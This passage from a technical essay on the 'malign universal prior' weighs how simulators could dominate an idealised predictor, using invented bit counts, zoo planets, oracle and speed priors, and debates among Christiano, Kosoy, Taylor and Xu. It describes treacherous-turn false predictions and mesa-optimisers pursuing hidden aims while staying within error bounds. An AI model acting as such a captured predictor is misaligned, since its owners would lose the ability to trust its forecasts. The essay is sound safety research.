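| Source code | 730 bits | 730 bits | 940 bits |
| Physics P | 440 bits | 400 bits | 400 to 1,000 bits |
| Source code and P | 130 bits | 130 bits | 340 to 940 bits |

Supplying the source code shortens the pointers. The margin falls from 40 bits to zero against simulators under the same laws, and to −210 against simulators under other laws, whose program still needs 210 bits to describe a universe that the direct hypothesis doesn't contain. Supplying the physics shortens the description of the laws and leaves the margin at 40 bits against simulators who live under P. The last column gives a range because inhabitants of another universe choose which laws to simulate. Their program saves the 600 bits only if it can use P to pick out the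 right simulation among the many that they run.

The 30-bit search assumes that the code is easy to recognise. On Earth it would be a pattern of magnetisation on a hard drive moving through space with the planet. If a program needs another 200 bits to read such a pattern, the direct hypothesis grows from 730 to 930 bits. Simulators can write the code in whatever form a search would find most easily and put their data next to it, so their hypothesis stays at 730 bits. The margin would then be 200 bits, five times what it was before the designer supplied anything.

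Giving the machine a bridge rule that describes how this type of computer stores its code would remove the 200 bits, but simulators who build the same type of computer would also satisfy the rule.

### Zoos

Taylor argues that simulators can use simulation warfare to influence a predictor even if it makes the anthropic update itself. In her example, people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. Aliens feed their copies of the predictor the same data, followed by a message of their own. If the aliens own most of the copies, a predictor that reasons correctly about which copy it is will expect the aliens' message.

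Perhaps a predictor could tell that a simulated person isn't real. Taylor replies that the aliens could use real planets and nanobots, as Dai's simulators do. She calls such planets zoos. With a thousand zoos for each natural Earth, the aliens' message would get a probability of 99.9 per cent, or a margin of about 10 bits. A search for the source code would find it on all 1,001 planets. Cohen's program has the same problem, because it samples worlds that contain important predictors, and some of those worlds contain zoos.

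Taylor considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth probably has more influence than a zoo. To measure this influence, the designer would have to know which regions of space matter before the predictor had learned anything. If the measure overvalued some region, the aliens could give their zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about finding a good enough measure, and so was Christiano when she discussed it with him.

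Kosoy thought nobody would need to write such a measure by hand. An agent with the right goals would act as if it were on the Earth where its choices have the largest effects, even if it thought it was probably in a zoo. But if the agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher, it relies on predictions about the teacher, and the aliens can corrupt those predictions.

Her proposal for the second part of the task relies on the fact that simulators lose weight if they make false predictions all the time. The agent can infer the teacher's goals in periods when the hypotheses agree about the teacher, and it heavily discounts periods when they disagree. Taylor found this reasonable if an agent that learns only intermediate goals is good enough. The proposal works only if the correct hypothesis has enough weight for the agent to notice the disagreement, so the margin has to be small first.

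### Knowledge in front of the data

Rathmanner and Hutter proposed handling short sequences by putting background knowledge before the observations. Suppose the predictor receives an encyclopedia followed by the camera's record. Every surviving hypothesis must then output both. The direct program has to find the encyclopedia in its simulated world, read it, and then switch to the camera. If that takes 60 extra bits, the direct program grows to 1,100 bits.

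Simulators copy whatever the predictor receives, so the encyclopedia adds nothing to their program. Their margin over the direct program rises from 40 bits to 100. If the predictor's input cable is as easy to locate as the camera, the direct program could avoid this increase by reading the cable instead, but the margin would still be 40 bits. The encyclopedia rules out simulators who can't reproduce it exactly. Otherwise its text doesn't change the odds, because both hypotheses predict every word of it.

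### Knowledge in an oracle

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a machine that stores background knowledge on a second input tape, called an oracle. The oracle holds everything the predictor's owner can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. Programs can read the oracle but don't have to print it. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when the oracle contains q and coin flips supply the program.

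A program is short on this machine if it takes few bits to specify given what the owner already has. The paper's example is the text of *Hamlet*, which takes many words to write out but only a few to identify if the reader knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that everyone agree on one minimal machine U and put interpreters for their preferred languages into q. A program in any of those languages then needs only a short extra pointer to its interpreter.

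Giving the machine a snapshot of the web would remove much of the difference between the language in which the Game of Life takes 6 bytes and the one in which it takes 96. The snapshot contains both programs and both interpreters, so specifying either version takes about as many bits as its address in the snapshot.

The choice of machine still matters. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can build a finite q into the machine, since U with q as its oracle behaves exactly like some other universal machine with an empty oracle. Choosing the oracle's contents is therefore a way of choosing the reference machine, and an oracle with a simulator program on its first page would act much like V_S. Ebtekar and colleagues do have a reason for their choice that the designer of V_S lacks, because q is supposed to be what the owner really has access to.

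Their main theorem compares M^q with a predictor μ_p that runs on the code p. For every data string x,

loss of M^q on x − loss of μ_p on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant,

where the loss is the log loss, and MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which the loss of M^q would fall if p were in the oracle next to q. A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A further theorem shows that no short procedure, even a random one, can be expected to create code with much information of this kind. The constant depends only on U, and the paper suggests choosing U to keep it small.

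This guarantee doesn't rule out a treacherous turn. Suppose the oracle contains the company's old forecasting software at a 20-bit address. Ignoring the constant, M^q can lose at most 20 bits more than the old software over all time. If the old software has lost 5,000 bits through ordinary errors by the day of the important decision, and M^q has lost only 400, then M^q could lose another 4,620 bits and still satisfy the theorem. A false prediction by simulators with a 40-bit margin would add about 40 bits to its loss.

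The theorem also applies only to log loss. If a predictor must commit to a 0 or a 1 at each step, some sequence makes M^q wrong every time, although one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity, though they don't discuss simulators. They define "saferous" responses as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout an AI system's training, the training data support "saferous" as well as "safe".

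### Does shared knowledge help the simulators?

Knowledge in the oracle reduces the margin only if it shortens the direct hypothesis more than it shortens the simulators' program. Mathematics and programming tools shorten both, and so does a physics textbook if the simulators' universe follows the laws it describes.

Knowledge about the camera's location can consist of coordinates or descriptions. Coordinates that lead from the beginning of the universe to the camera help only the direct hypothesis, because they don't lead to a copy of the camera somewhere else. Descriptions, such as the shapes of the continents or the camera's circuit diagram, fit a faithful copy of the planet just as well.

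Suppose the oracle reduces P to a 20-bit address, and descriptions cut each pointer to 120 bits. If the starting conditions take 100 bits, the direct hypothesis and the simulators under the same laws each take 20 + 100 + 120 = 240 bits, and the margin is zero. Coordinates that saved the direct hypothesis another 50 bits would make the margin −50. People have very little knowledge of such coordinates. A star map gives positions relative to the Earth, so it helps only a program that has already located the Earth or a copy of it.

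Simulators under other laws can gain more. In the table above, free source code put them 210 bits behind, the length of their own laws. A snapshot of the web includes programs for the Game of Life and many other cellular automata. If one of these is the simulators' universe, a 30-bit address could replace the 210 bits, leaving them only 30 bits behind, provided the rest of the oracle helped both sides equally.

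Predictions also depend on whether the predictor reads its past data as a history or looks them up in the oracle. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a long run of zeros. If the predictor reads the zeros as a history, the probability that the next bit is a one approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the zeros are in the oracle, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because no hypothesis has had to predict them.

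The same applies to simulators who have made a false prediction. A history that includes the true bit eliminates their program. If the owner puts the whole record in the oracle and starts again, a program that reads the same simulators' output from that point on has its full prior weight. The paper recommends fresh starts for someone who wants a separate limit on the loss in each episode, but this multiplies the limit on the total loss by the number of episodes. An owner who restarted before each of 100 important decisions could suffer 100 false predictions from the same simulators. With one continuous history and feedback after each decision, a confident false prediction would work only once.

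### Removing the bridge rules

In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argued that the simulators' advantage comes from bridge rules. In her example, wizards summon a very intelligent being to save their world. The laws of that world are simple, and positing simulators does little to explain them. But the being also wants to know why it is itself and not, for example, a milkmaid. Positing simulators would explain that in few bits, because they would care about the being's decisions and would put its point of view where a short program can read it.

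Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism has no bridge rules, so its hypotheses describe the world but don't need to specify which part of it produces the agent's data. She claimed that malign hypotheses would still exist in this theory but would no longer have an astronomical advantage over the true one. Without the pointers, the invented lengths are 700 bits for both the direct hypothesis and the simulators under the same laws, and 910 bits for the simulators under other laws.

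Christiano agreed that this would take away one of the simulators' advantages, but he didn't think it would solve the problem. Kosoy wanted to use confidence thresholds against the remaining malign hypotheses. Christiano pointed out that these thresholds work only if the direct hypothesis is within about 30 bits of its malign rival. He thought simulators would still gain a lot by concentrating on influential decisions.

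Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis couldn't, since nothing else would be left to explain. Christiano didn't name anything. Her question is strong because the anthropic update saves bits on singling out a predictor's data, and a hypothesis without a bridge rule doesn't single out any data. But the number of copies may still matter. If the theory gave every copy of the predictor equal weight, a billion zoos for each natural Earth would give the simulators an advantage of about 30 bits, the most the threshold allows.

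She described one case in which an agent should believe in simulators. If the simulators' preferences explained the exact value of a physical constant, and no other theory did, that would be real evidence that they exist. She also suspected that two agents in the same universe who used her theory would come to agree, which would keep an AI system's beliefs in line with its user's. She had not proved this or stated it as an exact theorem.

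Christiano preferred an agent that chooses actions by their effects on things it values and uses induction only to help it do so. Malign hypotheses might then dominate the agent's predictions about its own experiences without dominating its estimates of what matters. Kosoy replied that her theory does something similar.

The choice of machine can still affect the comparison through the laws of physics. Suppose P takes 900 bits on some machine, so that the direct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits without its pointer. Simulators under other laws might use a language in which P takes only 600 bits. With 210 bits for their laws, their program would take 210 + 600 + 100 = 910 bits, and the threshold would no longer work because of their 90-bit lead. The direct program could use the same language by running a computer built under the simulators' laws. If setting up that computer takes 25 bits in addition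 to the 210 for the laws, the direct hypothesis takes 935 bits. The simulators' lead is then 25 bits, and the threshold works again.

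## Machines with limited running time

All the machines discussed so far can run a program for any number of steps. Nobody can build a predictor that does this, because no algorithm computes the universal prior. Wyeth notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that any real robot must use an approximation, and that the malign-prior argument may or may not apply to it. An approximation limits how long programs can be, how many steps they can take, or both.

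A commenter under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimated that if every atom in the universe tested one program per Planck time, an extremely short unit of time, they would get through about 10^250 programs before the universe ran down. That is enough to test all programs up to a little over 800 bits long. By Xu's count, the program for simulators in the Game of Life takes 128 bits in the most compact of his four languages and 848 in the least compact, so the search would reach it in the first language but not in the second. Without a limit on running time, switching from the first language to the second would lower the program's weight, but never to zero.

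### Translation takes time

The interpreter in the invariance theorem adds a fixed number of bits to a program, but the running time it adds grows with the length of the run.

In 1966, Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a machine with two work tapes can simulate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in at most a constant times T · log T steps. A machine with one work tape may need a constant times T² steps. The constants depend on the machines but not on T. Ignoring the constants, for a run of 2^200 steps, the two-tape machine takes at most 200 times as long as the original, and the one-tape machine may take 2^200 times as long.

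### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. In Xu's simplified description, the prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program of n bits that runs for t steps then has weight 2^(−n)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does.

Suppose that on U the direct program needs 2^200 steps to reproduce the data. The simulator program needs 2^230, because its inhabitants have to evolve before they can copy anything. The table applies the speed prior to the lengths used earlier, and then to machines that can run both programs only through an interpreter for U. It leaves out the interpreter's length and the constant in its slowdown, which add the same number of bits to both hypotheses. (The running times are invented, and the calculation is a derivation.)

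| Prior | Direct hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, length only | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits | 40 |
| U, speed prior | 1,240 bits | 1,230 bits | 10 |
| Interpreter with T · log T slowdown | 1,247.6 bits | 1,237.8 bits | 9.8 |
| Interpreter with T² slowdown | 1,440 bits | 1,460 bits | −20 |

When only length counts, an interpreter that both programs use doesn't change the margin between them. Under the speed prior, it leaves the margin unchanged only if it slows both programs by the same factor. If the interpreter squares the running times, the simulators' 30-bit handicap doubles to 60 bits, which is enough to put them behind. No fixed constant limits this shift, because it grows with the difference in running time.

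The T · log T slowdown changes the margin much less, by only about 3 bits even if one program ran for 2^100 steps and the other for 2^1,000. The invariance theorem therefore still holds almost unchanged among machines that simulate one another efficiently. But the number of work tapes, which nobody would call a contrived detail, can determine the sign of the margin.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by saying that different machines' predictions converge as data accumulate. When the objection is that nobody can compute the prior, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they cannot use both answers, because computable approximations need not converge.

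His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, it builds a sequence that starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, given the bits so far, and 0 otherwise. The prior therefore gives each later bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the first n bits shrinks to zero as n grows. But the sequence is computable, because a program can run the prior and apply this rule. An exact universal prior gives every computable sequence a positive probability, which no computable prior can do. Sterkenburg describes the same conflict and traces it to Putnam's critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

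Two approximations can each rule out a sequence that the other allows. In Neth's example, one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so Putnam's sequence for it is all zeros. A second prior assigns probability 1 to the all-zeros sequence. After a million zeros, the first gives another zero a probability of one half, and the second gives it a probability of 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives a positive probability to an event that another gives zero probability, the first must also give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

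The two approximations might come from different machines or be different ways of approximating the prior of a single machine, so agreeing on a natural machine would not guarantee convergence. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events, but this would exclude some computable sequences before anyone had seen any data, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

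A defender might say that her real prior is the uncomputable one and that she uses the approximation only to report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it cannot compute.

The loss of convergence matters once simulators deviate from the true data. Under an exact prior, observing the true bit eliminates them, and the direct hypothesis then dominates the predictions. If an approximation gives the direct hypothesis zero weight, no amount of data can increase that weight.

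### A prior cut off by length and running time

A commenter on Wyeth's post claimed that induction still behaves sensibly if one cuts it off at a fixed program length and running time, including keeping "a rough invariance" to the choice of machine. Bushnaq (2025) works out a version of this idea in *From SLT to AIT*. The machine has a fixed amount of tape and halts after a fixed number of steps on each prediction, and all programs of exactly N bits start with equal weight. Short programs still have an advantage, because one can pad them with bits that have no effect. If N is 1,000, a program that needs only 100 bits has 2^900 padded versions.

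The usual bound on total log loss still holds, but only relative to programs that stay within the limits. Switching to another machine increases the bound by the length of an interpreter, provided the second machine has enough extra time and tape to run it. *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, presented this insensitivity to the machine as a claim still to be proved and suggested that existing results on efficient simulation would be enough.

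The margin can depend on whether the second machine has that extra time. Suppose each prediction takes the direct program 2^200 steps and the simulator program 2^230, and the limit is 2^235. Both programs finish on U, where the margin is 40 bits. If the second machine runs them through an interpreter that makes them 1,024 times slower, the simulator program needs 2^240 steps, so it gets no weight, however short it is. The direct program still finishes in time. Raising the second machine's limit to 2^245 restores the 40 bits. The margin is therefore roughly invariant if the limit is adjusted to suit each machine, but not if every machine has the same limit.

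Bushnaq's result covers only predictors that fit within the limits, so Neth's dilemma does not contradict it. Putnam's sequence for the cut-off prior is computable, but the obvious program for computing it must run all 2^N programs at every step, which takes far too long to fit within those limits.

Another participant replied to the commenter that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe, because computing it is inefficient. The limit would then rule out the direct hypothesis along with the simulators. The remaining programs would be efficient shortcuts, perhaps including a better induction algorithm with its own prior. The commenter didn't mind, since most scientists also work with approximations.

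The critic answered that an induction algorithm might have goals of its own. Like the simulators, it could stay within the error bound and still choose when to make a false prediction. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such bounds would rule this out.

### Would the simulators be too slow?

Xu suggests that the speed prior might greatly reduce the simulators' weight, because they have to take control of their universe, work out its physics and simulate other universes before their program prints any useful predictions. He adds that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate.

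When a commenter argued that limits on time and memory remove most of the problem, Xu replied that such limits penalise all hypotheses, and he doubted that they would penalise simulators more than others. They penalise the direct hypothesis because a program that starts at the beginning of the universe must compute billions of years of history before it reaches the camera. In the table above, the speed prior adds 200 bits to the direct hypothesis and 230 to the simulators, so the margin changes by only 30 bits.

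Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain slower ones. Suppose a program classifies pictures by searching for a neural network and then running it. To use invented numbers, the search might take 1,000 steps to find a network that runs in 100 steps, or 2,000 steps to find one that runs in 50. For a single picture, the slower network gives the lower total, 1,100 steps against 2,050. A prior that favours speed would then favour the program with the slower network, and that network might use its extra steps to pursue some other aim.

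In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers whether a speed prior would make a predictor concentrate on the person in the sealed room. The prior would penalise the zoo hypothesis for the time needed to compute the large universe around the planet. She doesn't expect this to work, because a program can reason about the aliens without computing their universe. A short, fast program might contain some physics and an algorithm for estimating the results of calculations it has no time to complete.

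A commenter asked how this program would know what the aliens' message was without simulating them, and why it would outweigh a program for an Earth that no alien controls. The commenter suggested that many zoo hypotheses might each have about the same weight as the real Earth, and so outweigh it together. Taylor's argument shows that the simulators' side could need fewer than 2^230 steps. But programs that predict the person directly can also use shortcuts, and nobody has compared the two.

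Christiano and Kosoy disagreed about the same point in the comments on Xu's post. Christiano thought the universal prior's malignity was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it requires a predictor much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses. He argued that a predictor uses its computing power poorly if it finds and runs a hypothesis far smarter than the predictor's owner. Kosoy answered that the predictor could infer what the agents would do without running them. Christiano agreed that this was less wasteful, but still thought it a poor substitute for learning directly what those agents had learned.

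A harsher penalty on computation might work better. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same parameters in many places, much as a loop uses the same instructions many times. Without it, every step of the computation needs its own correctly set parameters. If each step took one bit to set, a million steps would add a million bits, whereas the speed prior adds about 20. Taylor thinks sufficiently large convolutional networks, which share weights and can simulate the Game of Life, have the same problem as the universal prior.

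### Simulators who cannot compute the prior

The writer nostalgebraist has objected that the uncomputability of the universal prior also limits the simulators. Because they live inside a program, they cannot compute the prior or simulate anyone who does, so any predictor they simulate must use a computable substitute. Someone then has to show that influence over the substitute would carry over to the universal prior, or vice versa.

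If the substitute runs many programs, one of them may be the simulators' own universe. Their simulation of the predictor would then contain a copy of themselves, running more slowly than they do. By the time the copy reached the moment when the predictor reads its output, the simulators would be long past that moment and unable to change what they had done. Nostalgebraist acknowledged that the simulators might infer the result without waiting for the simulation.

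The substitute would probably also favour fast programs, because people want answers soon. Universes full of stars and civilisations are slow to compute, so the simulators would have little weight in it. On this view, the simulators can influence the universal prior but can't understand it well enough to steer it, and they have no influence on the priors they can understand.

Several people replied. One argued that theorists often study an idealised problem first and correct for its differences from reality later, so it is reasonable to assume that the simulators approximate the prior well. They also denied that every method of induction favours fast computations, citing the enormous running times of theories in physics. Another described a predictor in a universe with far more computing power than the simulators have. This predictor could run the simulators' program to the end, while weaker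 approximations would stop too early and give the program no weight.

A third reply described influence that needs no simulation. A civilisation could send a rocket to the centre of its universe with a plaque recommending a television programme. Anyone who later computed that universe and looked at its centre would read the plaque. This shows that a civilisation can affect an observer it has never modelled, but the malign-prior argument requires it to match a particular camera's record first, which the plaque doesn't do.

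Christiano thought that uncomputability was not essential to the problem. He argued that a creature in a computable universe would have similar problems if it used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior. He also thought the problem would be unchanged if the prior were replaced with a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

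### Does the exact prior matter?

In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy rejects the idea that malignity comes from the strange features of Solomonoff's prior. She thinks three conditions are enough to produce it: the agent prefers simple explanations, it states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and actions, and it can reason well enough to estimate which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want. Hypotheses stated in those terms need the bridge rules that she blames for the simulators' advantage. She expects the same problem with speed priors and artificial neural networks.

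Kosoy thinks theorists use Solomonoff induction mainly because it avoids a technical difficulty. Ordinary theories of learning assume that the agent can compute the true hypothesis, but a real agent can't compute the universes it reasons about. A predictor with unlimited computing power doesn't have this difficulty, but using one makes malignity look like a result of that unlimited power.

If she is right, the details of the machine don't matter as long as the three conditions hold. But her case is informal, and she leaves the formal analysis for later. The conditions also aren't sufficient on every machine. The mirror machine V_D meets all three, since its prior favours short programs, it states its hypotheses as predictions of the observed bits, and it can run any computation, yet the direct hypothesis holds nearly all the weight. Her claim is more plausible for machines without a built-in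 hypothesis, but even there, the number of bits that simulators save on the bridge rule depends on the machine.

A system too weak to reason about other universes would not meet Kosoy's last condition. She considers relying on this weakness very dangerous, because the protection would disappear as the system became more capable.
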